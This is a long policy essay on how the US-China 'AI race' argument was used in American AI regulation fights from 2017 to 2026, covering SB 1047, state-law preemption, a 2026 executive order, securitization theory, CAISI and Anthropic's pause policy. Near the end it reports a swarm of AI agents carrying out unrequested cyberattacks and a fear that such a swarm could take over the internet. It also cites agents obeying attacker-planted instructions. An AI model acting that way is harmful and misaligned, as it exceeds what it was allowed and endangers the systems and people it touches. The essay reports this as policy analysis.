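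Abiri's replies vary in strength. A narrow gap suggests that speed won't produce a lasting lead, but a senator could equally conclude that America has no time to spare. Much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, and a review that Abiri cites found their effects on competitiveness generally small. That better supports the claim that rules do little harm to competitiveness than the claim that they speed up innovation. His third reply is the most useful to safety advocates because he keeps national security as the standard but denies that a bigger lead is the same as a safer country.

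Abiri sees a milder version of the Regulation Sacrifice in Beijing. In July 2023 Chinese regulators dropped a blanket licensing requirement from their draft rules on generative AI, partly to support the industry. But they kept compulsory algorithm filings and security assessments, and Chinese developers have come within months of the American frontier while following these binding rules. This counts against the claim that any rule would lose the race, although many of the Chinese rules concern political content more than safety.

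American speakers also use China as an example of too much regulation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, quotes one participant who wanted to "caution us against adopting regulations that China has put in place". Opponents of a rule can therefore cite China whether or not China has a similar one.

### Who used the argument first

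*When the Chips are Down* (2026), a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, traces how American companies used the story of a race with China between 2017 and 2025. Lu summarised it for Transformer, which Hashim edits. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funds AI safety work and is part of the history the paper covers. That gives the outlet a reason to go easy on safety advocates and their funders, although the summary names them.

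According to the summary, companies cited China to support whatever they wanted at the time. Mark Zuckerberg did so in 2018 to resist restrictions on Facebook. The defence contractor Palantir and the data company Scale AI did so to ask for a bigger Pentagon budget for AI, and the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Over roughly the same period, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale won one worth $249 million. OpenAI cited China in support of every proposal in its 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan, including looser copyright limits on training data.

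In a June 2023 essay against regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen used the China argument directly against AI safety, calling Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". He was replying to people who thought the greatest risk was losing control of AI, so he didn't need them to bring up China first.

People close to AI safety have been involved mainly as supporters of export controls. In 2021 a national commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, called for tighter controls on chip-making equipment and a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending. Jason Matheny, who later helped design the chip controls, had worked at the commission. After the release of ChatGPT, three ideas became popular with officials and their advisers: AGI was near, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would dominate everyone else for good. Transformer reports that Open Philanthropy helped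 fund two influential research centres, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and RAND. Dario Amodei credited his entente strategy to a RAND draft.

The people who wanted to restrict China's access to chips weren't asking for fewer rules in America. But they may have made people more likely to accept a premise that opponents of American regulation rely on, that the first country to build AGI wins everything. If that is true, a month's delay looks much more serious than it would in ordinary commercial competition.

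Amodei went further in July 2023. In testimony that Abiri quotes, he warned senators of "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security from AI within two to three years, and said that an American pause would hand power "to adversaries who do not share our values". The Future of Life Institute had called for a pause four months earlier. Amodei headed an AI company, but its founders were worried about safety, and his testimony is the closest match between a safety-minded speaker's words and those of the opponents of regulation. He testified about seven weeks after Andreessen's essay and five years after Zuckerberg's testimony, so he wasn't the source of the argument.

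### SB 1047

California's SB 1047, introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener and co-sponsored by the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, gave opponents a specific safety bill to attack. In July 2024 Wiener replied to two of its critics, the investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, in an open letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). He named safety and innovation as the bill's two goals and argued that it asked laboratories to formalise safety tests they had already promised to do. *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), published by his office, lists endorsements from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence. Former defence officials were thus vouching for rules on American developers, and this security language did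 not depend on beating China.

The bill's opponents brought up China themselves. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* describes a campaign website from Andreessen Horowitz that warned about China and gave Californians a form letter to send to their representatives. When the firm wrote to Wiener on 2 August, it made the broader claim that the bill would weaken America's position "as the global leader in technology" (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024).

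OpenAI opposed the California bill more subtly, saying in its letter of 21 August that it supported federal regulation that "ensures that the U.S. maintains its lead in AI development" (OpenAI, 2024). Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports the company's argument that only a clear federal framework would preserve America's advantage over rivals such as China. No such framework existed, so in practice this was an argument for having no binding rule yet. Wiener replied that OpenAI hadn't criticised a single provision of the bill. The China argument lets an opponent object to a state acting at all without discussing what the state proposes to do.

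OpenAI's letter is also the best example from the SB 1047 fight of language about American leadership that a safety advocate might have written. The company said it wanted regulation that would address risks and protect the American lead. But OpenAI had been warning about Chinese AI since 2017, so the resemblance doesn't show that it borrowed anything from the bill's supporters.

China was only one of many objections to the bill, and often not the first. Fortune (2024) reported that prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li, opposed it. The article covers opponents' objections to the bill's vague language and developers' fear of liability first, then concerns about small startups and open-source developers, and China last. Eight groups that asked Governor Gavin Newsom for a veto compared the bill with European law, writing in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor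 Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* that California "should not follow Europe's tech-skeptical lead".

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main stated objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost, when smaller models used in risky settings might be just as dangerous. He may have had other reasons, but the one he gave was not about China. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, which gives the supporters' account, discusses Nancy Pelosi's opposition and Andreessen Horowitz's confrontational campaign. Companies would probably have resisted the bill about as much if nobody had mentioned China, though a claim about national survival may have made a commercial complaint sound more respectable.

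### From the Senate to the White House

The next fight was over preemption, where federal law stops states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject. In spring 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI into Trump's budget bill. Abiri notes that the ban's supporters warned America would lose the AI arms race to China without it. Senator Ted Cruz held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" on 8 May, at which Sam Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". The House passed the bill with the ban in it two weeks later.

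In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state AI regulation. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal after a compromise collapsed. Even so, the China argument lost heavily in a chamber where leading members of both parties said America had to win. Most senators evidently believed they could want to beat China and still let states regulate AI. The vote does not support the idea that accepting the race makes deregulation inevitable.

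Three weeks after the Senate vote, the administration's AI Action Plan still called for removing regulatory barriers and discouraging state rules as part of achieving global dominance. Google and OpenAI had made similar requests in March. Google wanted federal law to preempt state laws on the most advanced models. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the government and complained that a patchwork of rules could undermine American leadership.

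On 23 January 2025 Trump ordered a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In March Anthropic, a safety-minded company, told the White House in a submission quoted by Abiri that it supported the effort to "maintain and strengthen America's dominance". Anthropic may have thought it needed this language to get a hearing for its proposals on testing and security. But the episode is evidence that safety-minded people adopted the language of officials, rather than the other way round.

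Attempts to preempt state AI laws continued after the plan. The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, advertised on Facebook and television about the race with China. Its chief executive said that uncoordinated state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". Republican leaders tried to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill late in 2025, but couldn't find the votes. Trump then signed an executive order against those laws in December. A president can't repeal state laws, so the order relied on lawsuits and the threat of withholding federal money. Lathrop GPM's *New executive order signals evolving federal approach to AI* treats it as the background to his next executive order. The China argument had helped keep preemption on the agenda, but Congress had still not passed it.

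### A campaign fund for the next Congress

In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a super PAC, Leading the Future, to change who sits in Congress. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Transformer reports that Leading the Future raised more than $100 million to help candidates who favour the industry's agenda and to fight policies that would, in the PAC's words, "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

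By that standard, a candidate who supports mandatory testing can be counted as helping China, whatever the candidate has said about China. Public First Action's $15 million campaign for Republicans who favour guardrails is one attempt to protect such candidates. Leading the Future's founders didn't need safety advocates to suggest the China theme. One founder was Andreessen's own firm, and the other came from a company that had been making the argument for eight years.

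A super PAC also makes it riskier for an advocate to stay quiet about China. If voters see advertisements on the subject only from opponents of regulation, a candidate may have to either accept the opponents' framing or leave the ads unanswered. Safety groups therefore have a practical reason to prepare a reply, though it needn't promise American dominance.

### The order that Trump postponed

The clearest use of the China argument came in May 2026, against a policy that required nothing of AI companies. Anthropic had limited the release of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding ways into computer systems, for fear that hackers would use it to attack critical infrastructure. The administration responded by drafting an executive order, mostly about strengthening the government's own computer defences. The draft also invited developers to give the government access to their most powerful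 models for up to 90 days before release.

According to Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026), the draft would have required little. Participation was voluntary, and the drafters had added a clause saying that nothing in the section authorised mandatory licensing. The White House invited the heads of leading AI companies to a signing ceremony on 21 May. It called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to begin, when some executives were already flying to Washington.

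Trump told reporters that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody", and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. David Sacks, who had left his post as AI adviser in March, had called him that morning. According to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, Sacks had reportedly indicated earlier in the week that he wouldn't oppose the plan. But he now warned that voluntary vetting would become licensing in practice and slow releases, and that a later administration could make it compulsory. Frazier and Rozenshtein add that he reportedly raised the danger of handing China the lead. Zuckerberg and Elon Musk also spoke to Trump, although PYMNTS reports that Musk denied pressing him to shelve the order.

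Sacks's concern about delay was reasonable. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, agree that 90 days is a significant delay when companies are releasing models so quickly, and that a company which took part would release its model later than one which didn't. But the company could have kept working on its next model during the review. A later release might even slow Chinese competitors, since they learn from what American companies publish, as DeepSeek did from OpenAI's o1. The company would lose sales during the wait, and America would lose some of the benefits of using the model, but those losses are different from losing a lead in what American laboratories can build.

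China also may not have been Trump's main reason. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the discussions as saying that the president "just hates regulation". Others in the industry questioned why the Treasury would have a leading role in computer security. Still, China was the reason Trump gave in public. Citing China let him reject a voluntary safety measure without arguing that the measure was unsafe or unpopular.

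Safety advocates had made their own case to Trump three days earlier, in a letter in which more than 60 of his supporters asked for mandatory testing and government approval of powerful models. Humans First, a conservative group, organised the letter. The signatories listed in The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* include Steve Bannon, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute. They compared AI to nuclear systems and aviation, and warned that it could help people design bioweapons or break into infrastructure. The passages from the letter in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) and Gizmodo's *Steve Bannon petitions Trump to review new AI models before their release* refer to American strength and security but don't mention China.

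Trump's explanation therefore didn't echo the letter. The source who spoke to Axios dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted", using a common insult for people who fear AI will end in catastrophe. If the source was right about the mood in the White House, opponents were treating the advocates' support as a reason to distrust the order, not borrowing their arguments. Patriotic language apparently did little to change that, even when it came from Bannon.

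Anthropic was the only safety-minded supporter of the order to argue from the American lead over China. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports that Anthropic offered two scenarios for 2028 in a 2026 policy paper. In one, the United States secures its advantage in computing power, and in the other, authoritarian regimes set the rules for AI. Anthropic and Trump agreed that the lead mattered enormously but disagreed about whether a voluntary test would endanger it. The reports of the telephone calls do not suggest that Sacks or Trump used the paper against the order, and there is no sign that it helped protect the order.

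Trump signed the order on 2 June, twelve days after postponing it. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the text nearly identical to the leaked draft. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, describes the main changes. The period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, though some industry officials had wanted 14, and the commerce secretary gained a formal role in consultations. The signed order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), keeps the clause ruling out mandatory licensing and promises to enhance "our global AI dominance".

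So the opponents won only a shorter review, and the order was still signed. The measure was already so weak that they had little left to remove. Frazier and Rozenshtein had concluded from the postponement that voluntary testing was the most this administration would accept, not a first step towards something stronger. The signed order is consistent with that view. It also shows that a government can use dominance language to introduce a safety measure and to limit it in the same document.

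### Would silence have helped?

Defenders of leadership language can reply that companies were citing China to argue against regulation years before most safety advocates mentioned it, and that if advocates had kept quiet, only the companies would have been talking about it. The dates support the claim about timing, and the opponents of regulation quoted here did not cite a safety advocate as their authority on China in any of these fights.

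Supporters of regulation can answer the China argument without promising to beat China. Wiener cited the support of former defence officials, and the Humans First letter raised concerns about bioweapons and infrastructure. Scott Alexander accepted the race but disputed how much the rules would cost. Abiri disputed that speed brings security. Officials can use any of these answers when a company invokes China, and Abiri's argument doesn't require anyone to agree that a bigger lead is always better.

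The results don't show which reply works best. SB 1047's supporters argued from safety and security, and the governor vetoed the bill, giving another reason. The ban on state AI laws failed in the Senate even though many senators wanted to beat China. The 2026 order survived in a weaker form, with support from Bannon's populists, Anthropic, OpenAI and parts of the administration. There are too few cases, and too many other influences on each, to attribute any of these outcomes to the language people used.

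If safety advocates' leadership language helped the campaign against regulation, it most plausibly did so by making the claim that America must win more credible. An official who hears this from companies may suspect that they want fewer rules, but may find it more believable from someone who fears AI and has less obvious reason to want it built quickly. Opponents would then benefit from the advocates' words without repeating them, so comparing quotations could miss the effect. However, none of the officials in these cases has described being persuaded this way, and Sacks and Cruz did not need persuading because they had other reasons to dislike the rules.

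## How security language changes what safety means and who decides it

One objection from AI ethics can apply even when advocates leave China out of the argument, as Scott Wiener did when he cited former defence officials in support of SB 1047. The objection is that once AI becomes a matter of national security, different people take charge of it and look for different harms. If so, warning about bioweapons can do some of the same damage as promising to beat China.

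### How an issue becomes a security issue

The objection draws on the theory of securitization, which explains how presenting an issue as a threat to survival makes secrecy and other exceptional measures acceptable. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, and they and their colleagues became known as the Copenhagen School. They focused on how people come to treat an issue as a threat, more than on whether the threat was real. *Reconceptualizing the Audience in Securitization Theory* explains that when a leader or institution declares a threat, the declaration is only a "securitizing move" until an audience accepts it.

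The book treats the declaration as an act. In a passage that E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* quotes, it compares the declaration to "betting, giving a promise, naming a ship". Someone who says "I bet you ten pounds" makes a bet by saying so. Similarly, if a president declares AI a security matter and Congress believes the president, the declaration changes what the government may do about AI, even if it is mistaken.

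The Copenhagen School distrusted this power. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), its members warned that security puts the state at the centre and can lead to excessive responses outside legal and political limits. Later scholars added that securitization often needs no emergency and can happen through the routine work of bureaucracies. That version fits AI better, since most of the changes have come through contracts, company policies and the duties of government agencies.

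The theory also helps to divide responsibility between advocates and officials. An advocate with no public office can make a securitizing move, but officials have to accept it before much happens, and they may accept a different version from the one the advocate proposed. In security language the threat is AI itself, while in dominance language it is Chinese AI, which makes American AI part of the defence. An advocate who persuades a senator that AI is a matter of national survival can't control which of these the senator will believe.

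### AI companies as national assets

The AI Now Institute is a research group critical of the large technology companies. Its *US-China AI Race* (2023) describes how American officials and companies came to treat AI firms as national strategic assets. A think tank chaired by Eric Schmidt called technology platforms "tools of statecraft too powerful to ignore". On that view, breaking up a technology company would weaken the country. Twelve former senior defence officials made roughly that argument against antitrust bills in 2021, and Politico later found that all twelve had ties to organisations linked to or funded by big technology companies.

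But security arguments don't always protect big companies. The national commission on AI, which Schmidt also chaired, called the concentration of the industry a threat to American competitiveness, because startups couldn't afford the computing power and government was losing its experts to a few firms. In his July 2021 order on competition, Biden rejected the idea that America should tolerate monopolies at home to fight foreign ones. AI Now welcomed the order but thought the proposals that followed the commission's report were superficial. One proposal was a national store of data and computing power for researchers, which the government would probably have had to rent from the same big companies.

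Companies also moved closer to the armed forces. AI Now dates the treatment of AI as a security issue to a shift by the Biden administration in 2024. OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses that January, and Meta offered its Llama models to American security agencies in November. In February 2025 Google ended its ban on using its AI for weapons, which it had adopted after employee protests in 2018. These ties bring companies customers and political protection, but also obligations. The Trump administration wants companies to put less effort into targeted advertising and more into national security, and export controls have cost Nvidia sales.

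The arguments so far concern companies and officials, but AI Now's *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) directly accuses people who fear catastrophe. It says that those most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed the industry along. It argues that warnings about all-powerful AI make flawed systems look impressive, which attracts users and investors, and that they support the idea that America must keep such dangerous tools from China. It also argues that these warnings reduce the policy debate to whether AI should go faster or slower, which leaves little room for nurses who want a say in how hospitals use AI, or for parents who don't want facial recognition in their children's classrooms.

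The point about nurses and parents is the strongest part of the argument. Someone can support slower AI development without ever asking whether a particular school should use AI at all. The claim about speeding up the industry has much weaker support. Brennan and colleagues cite an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI who now fears it, and a line from OpenAI's founding statement, but neither measures anyone's influence. The argument also depends on the danger being mostly imaginary, which was easier to maintain in mid-2025 than in 2026, after Anthropic had held back Mythos for fear of what hackers would do with it.

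### How safe is safe enough?

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how the meaning of safety changes. It starts with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found formal risk analysis. Starr held that engineers can estimate how often a reactor will fail and how many people it will kill, but that the public and its representatives should decide whether that risk is acceptable. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he took to be the risk people accept in everyday life.

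A limit like this is called a risk threshold, and someone has to act when the risk goes above it. Starr considered it a sign of autocracy when technical experts set a society's thresholds themselves. No legislature or regulator has agreed on thresholds for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have chosen their own, using a supposed arms race and speculative existential risks as the excuse.

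They call the result "safety revisionism", in which AI developers keep the vocabulary of safety engineering but weaken its meaning. In engineering, a safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. It must start from a threshold. On one standard scale, a safety function at the strictest level may fail no more than 0.01% of the times it is needed, while the loosest level allows up to 10%. AI developers have borrowed the term for arguments that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without saying what counts as a catastrophe or what probability of one is acceptable.

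Testing has changed in a similar way. Aviation regulators approve a particular design of aircraft against requirements for how it will fly, but AI developers test general models on general tasks, and success at puzzles is weak evidence of how a model will do in a war. One Israeli algorithm used data from phone towers to estimate how many civilians an attack in Gaza might affect, but it did not account for phones that were switched off or children who had no phone. Testing a model's general abilities would not reveal that flaw, because it comes from how the armed forces used the data.

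Khlaaf and Myers West think the weaker vocabulary also makes safety easier to dismiss. JD Vance told the Paris summit that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" but by building, and his first example was reliable power plants. Safety engineering is a large part of what makes a power plant reliable. They argue that Vance could treat safety and reliability as opposites because people in AI had already stopped associating the word "safety" with reliability.

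The criticism of thresholds is convincing. In the documents the paper quotes, companies make promises about catastrophe that no outsider could check. Safety advocates can partly answer that Starr's method works best when engineers can estimate failure rates, and nobody has a failure rate for losing control of an AI. But that is a reason to say openly how much uncertainty the public is being asked to accept, and it doesn't justify letting developers decide.

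The evidence against safety organisations is weaker. To support the claim that the race is an excuse to adopt AI faster, Khlaaf and Myers West cite, among other works, a newspaper article by Dario Amodei and Matt Pottinger and a magazine article by Dan Hendrycks and Schmidt. Hendrycks wanted mandatory testing and opposed an American bid for monopoly, so he is an odd example of someone giving up safeguards for speed. Khlaaf and Myers West treat companies and campaigners as one group, but their examples of careless deployment come from armed forces and the companies that supply them.

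The critics also use the language of American leadership that they criticise. Khlaaf and Myers West warn that weak standards may put America at a disadvantage against China, and they say that strict nuclear standards helped America gain its technological edge. In 2023, AI Now recommended competition enforcement as a way to serve the national interest. These examples make it hard to argue that such language always corrupts the cause it serves. Khlaaf and Myers West also want to preserve military standards, and they object to AI companies replacing them.

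### Suspicion of people with Chinese roots

When officials declare a threat, they also suggest whom to suspect. A researcher who followed American coverage of the AI race for AI Now in 2022 and 2023 argues in a peer-reviewed article that the coverage revives an old fear of Asian takeover. The article calls the new version the "Yellow Techno-Peril".

Some coverage presents the race as a clash of civilisations. An Air Force general suggested that American military AI was more ethical because America was a "Judeo-Christian society", and a journalist traced China's advantage in AI to Confucius. If the two countries differ that deeply, a deal between them looks hopeless. Other statements treat people of Chinese origin as extensions of the Chinese state. The FBI director, for example, called China a "whole-of-society" threat.

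The article connects this way of thinking to the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ran from 2018 to 2022. It was meant to catch economic spies, but grew to cover almost any case with a link to China, and 88% of the people charged were of Chinese heritage. According to Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Concerns Become Unjust*, only 27% of cases ended in a conviction, even after prosecutors reduced many of the charges. In January 2024, a House spending bill included a proposal to fund the programme again.

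This is good evidence of a pattern of suspicion, but not good evidence that talk of an AI race caused it. The initiative covered trade secrets of all kinds and began when talk of an AI race was still fairly new. Attacks on Asian Americans rose sharply in 2020, and Costs of War, a research project at Brown University, connects that rise with COVID-19. The researcher closely read articles for their assumptions about China, a method that can't show how readers behaved afterwards. The best support for a causal link is from 1982, when two car workers in Detroit beat Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draftsman, to death and blamed him for Japanese competition.

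The rhetoric that the article criticises comes from officials, soldiers, journalists and businesspeople, not safety advocates. Schmidt, who said that AI should follow "American values", is a partial exception because he later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. The article cites the Future of Life Institute only as an opponent of the race, for a 2015 open letter against a military AI arms race. The safety movement's closest connection to the rhetoric is through its allies. In 2021 Senator Tom Cotton, a China hawk, co-sponsored a bill to deny Chinese citizens visas for graduate study in science and technology. Public First Action, the AI safety group, now backs him because he favours guardrails, but its support also helps the rest of his programme.

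### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

One way to check the critics' claim is to look at an institute that the government renamed but kept running. In November 2023 the Biden administration announced an AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, became its head of AI safety. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The table compares its work under Biden with the tasks in Lutnick's announcement.

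| Area | AI Safety Institute, 2023–24 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing American models | Voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary agreements, with a focus on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | Not listed |
| Discrimination | Outside partners encouraged to find and fix it | Not listed |
| Foreign models | Not in the founding announcement | Assess rivals' systems for hidden flaws and foreign influence |
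| Work abroad | A network of safety institutes | Resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" and seek American dominance of standards |

As the critics would predict, discrimination disappeared from the institute's remit, weapons stayed, and competition with China was added. But the timing is harder to fit to their theory. In November 2024, still under Biden, the institute set up a task force with defence, energy and homeland security agencies to test models for security risks, while work on fairness continued. Wired reported that in March 2025, three months before the institute was renamed, NIST removed "AI fairness" and "AI safety" from its instructions to outside partners and asked them to reduce "ideological bias" instead. The administration was campaigning against what it saw as left-wing bias in AI and didn't need a security argument for that.

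The critics fear that security will push out regulation. Lutnick had almost the opposite complaint about the old institute, saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". If advocates hoped that security language would win over sceptical Republicans, it failed with at least one of them, although he kept the security tests.

Loss of control is also missing from Lutnick's examples of the "demonstrable risks" that CAISI should concentrate on, which should worry safety advocates more than anyone. Officials who think in terms of security can imagine an enemy with a weapon more easily than an American product that nobody can control. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 restored a little of the older agenda by giving CAISI a part in research on understanding and controlling AI systems. Under the same plan, NIST was to remove misinformation, diversity and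 climate change from its guidance on AI risk.

CAISI's work since then has served both safety and the race. In September 2025 it reported that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were twelve times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow instructions planted by an attacker. This is useful to anyone thinking of using DeepSeek, but Lutnick presented the report as proof that American AI was far ahead. The same month, OpenAI said that CAISI had also found two security flaws in its ChatGPT agent, which the company fixed within a day. But the Commerce Department's 2026 estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind measures progress in the race, not safety.

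### What the security agencies add

Defenders of security language can point out that the institute survived, and that an administration hostile to regulation kept a team that tests advanced models. Trump's order of June 2026 then invited developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. People who think officials in Washington listen only to arguments from national strength would expect a body mainly about fairness to have closed. Perhaps it would have, but there is no second institute to compare this one with.

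Britain offers a rough comparison. In February 2025 its government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Britain had a Labour government, so the kind of hostility to regulation that Trump's officials express can't fully explain what both institutes lost. This supports the critics. But Khlaaf and Myers West cite a Politico headline that described Britain as dancing to Vance's tune, and American pressure may have mattered more than the logic of security.

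Security agencies also know things that civilian regulators don't. A tester without access to secret information can't tell whether a model's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon. Security officials may also be more persuasive to some audiences. Anatol Lieven, a scholar of international relations, has argued for treating climate change as a security threat partly because conservatives respect military officers. He accepts, though, that states can overreact, as they did in the war on terror.

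This expertise comes with secrecy. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that companies conceal how they build their systems and armed forces conceal how they use them, so the public can't judge whether either has been careful enough. Security agencies are also no better than anyone else at finding discrimination in hiring software. CAISI can concentrate on weapons with little harm if another body has the staff and legal powers to deal with discrimination, but it is harmful for officials to treat CAISI's list as the whole of AI safety.

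### Did safety advocates cause the change?

The critics show that some safety advocates went along with the change, but not that those advocates caused it. AI Now's 2023 history blames mostly technology companies and the defence establishment, and the companies that opened their models to the military had commercial reasons. Neither AI Now's reports nor Khlaaf and Myers West trace a particular decision, such as dropping work on discrimination, to something a safety advocate said. The critics are also a small, overlapping group. Myers West co-wrote both the 2025 report and the paper on risk thresholds, and the researcher who studied the coverage of China was an AI Now fellow.

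Advocates probably contributed in two ways. Transformer describes how analysts worried about AGI helped persuade officials that it was near and would bring lasting power. That belief made the companies building it look like national assets. Safety researchers also developed tests for dangerous abilities such as hacking and weapons design. When Lutnick wanted a narrower institute, he could keep those tests and drop the rest. The researchers hadn't asked him to drop anything, and many would have ranked loss of control first.

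## How a commitment to staying ahead limits calls to slow down

An advocate who tells officials that a Chinese lead in AI would be a catastrophe implies that any American slowdown must be shorter than the current American lead. If China is eight months behind, as the Commerce Department estimated for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a nine-month delay would put China ahead. If safety work turns out to need two years, the advocate has to retract the earlier claim, find a way to slow China too, or ask for less time than the work needs.

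Political scientists study a related problem called rhetorical entrapment. Frank Schimmelfennig developed the idea in *The Community Trap* (2001), which asks why the European Union agreed to admit the countries of Central and Eastern Europe. Several member governments expected to lose money or influence through enlargement, but they had long described the Union as a community for all of Europe's liberal democracies. Supporters of enlargement held them to that description, and the reluctant governments couldn't openly refuse without looking like hypocrites.

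An advocate's later statements may match earlier ones because the advocate still believes them, so consistency alone is weak evidence that past statements limit what the advocate can ask for. Better evidence would be that an advocate wanted a longer slowdown and gave it up because of past statements, or that opponents used those statements to argue against the slowdown. The best-documented case to check is Dario Amodei, a company head who has argued at length for American leadership and, since September 2026, for a slowdown.

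### From a coalition of democracies to a conditional pause

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mostly about the good AI could do, Amodei set out his entente strategy, in which a coalition of democracies outbuilds its rivals in AI and limits their access to chips. He hoped a temporary lead might become a lasting one, an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. The strategy includes no restraint on American developers. Unlike Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan, it also has no stage at which the coalition gives up part of its lead for safety.

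Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, replied the same month in "The AGI Entente Delusion". He wrote that the strategy was gaining ground among AI safety people as well as in national security and technology circles. He objected mainly that it assumes the coalition can control what it builds. He thought developers were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so the winner would lose control of the AGI and everyone would suffer. He wanted America and China each to stop its own companies from building uncontrollable AI, while they kept competing on AI that people can control. He thought both countries could do this out of self-interest.

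In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the release made chip controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". He thought American companies had to have better models than Chinese ones. In an interview with Schneider, who runs the ChinaTalk newsletter, he said that three to five American companies could build models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company now could too. He wanted to restrict chip sales to China, with no slowdown in America.

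A year later, Amodei wrote more about AI's dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology*. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*, he argued that democracies had to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. He discussed chip controls, safety research and transparency rules, none of which would necessarily make an American company slow down.

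In February 2026 Anthropic made having a lead a formal condition for pausing. It rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it promises to have in place as its models become more capable. Anthropic had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* that, under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The condition covers American competitors as well as Chinese ones, so OpenAI or Google could keep Anthropic from pausing just as DeepSeek could, and they are usually much closer behind.

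Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argued that democracies "must lead" in AI and that their task was largely to avoid squandering their advantage. Fudan University has published an account of another report, apparently also from Anthropic, on when a pause would make sense. One laboratory stopping alone would achieve much less than a collective pause, because its competitors would move ahead. Well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop together, under effective checks, which, as the Fudan account points out, makes Chinese participation essential.

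### A slowdown no longer than the lead

By September 2026 Amodei wanted AI companies to slow down, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, which is known as recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

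He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, nearly the same access as employees, and Anthropic committed itself to this at once. Second, companies in democracies would agree to safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, which would require an exemption from American antitrust law. Third, democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Any slowdown depended on the second and third steps, which needed other companies or governments to agree. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observes that the first step, the only one Anthropic took alone, lets outsiders check its work without slowing it down.

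Amodei also set a limit on how far democracies could slow down among themselves, which Bauschard (2026) describes in *The Race to What?* as the size of the American lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Bauschard quotes Amodei's warning that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger". Amodei expected Chinese developers to take less care over alignment. He argued that even if they kept control of their AI, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

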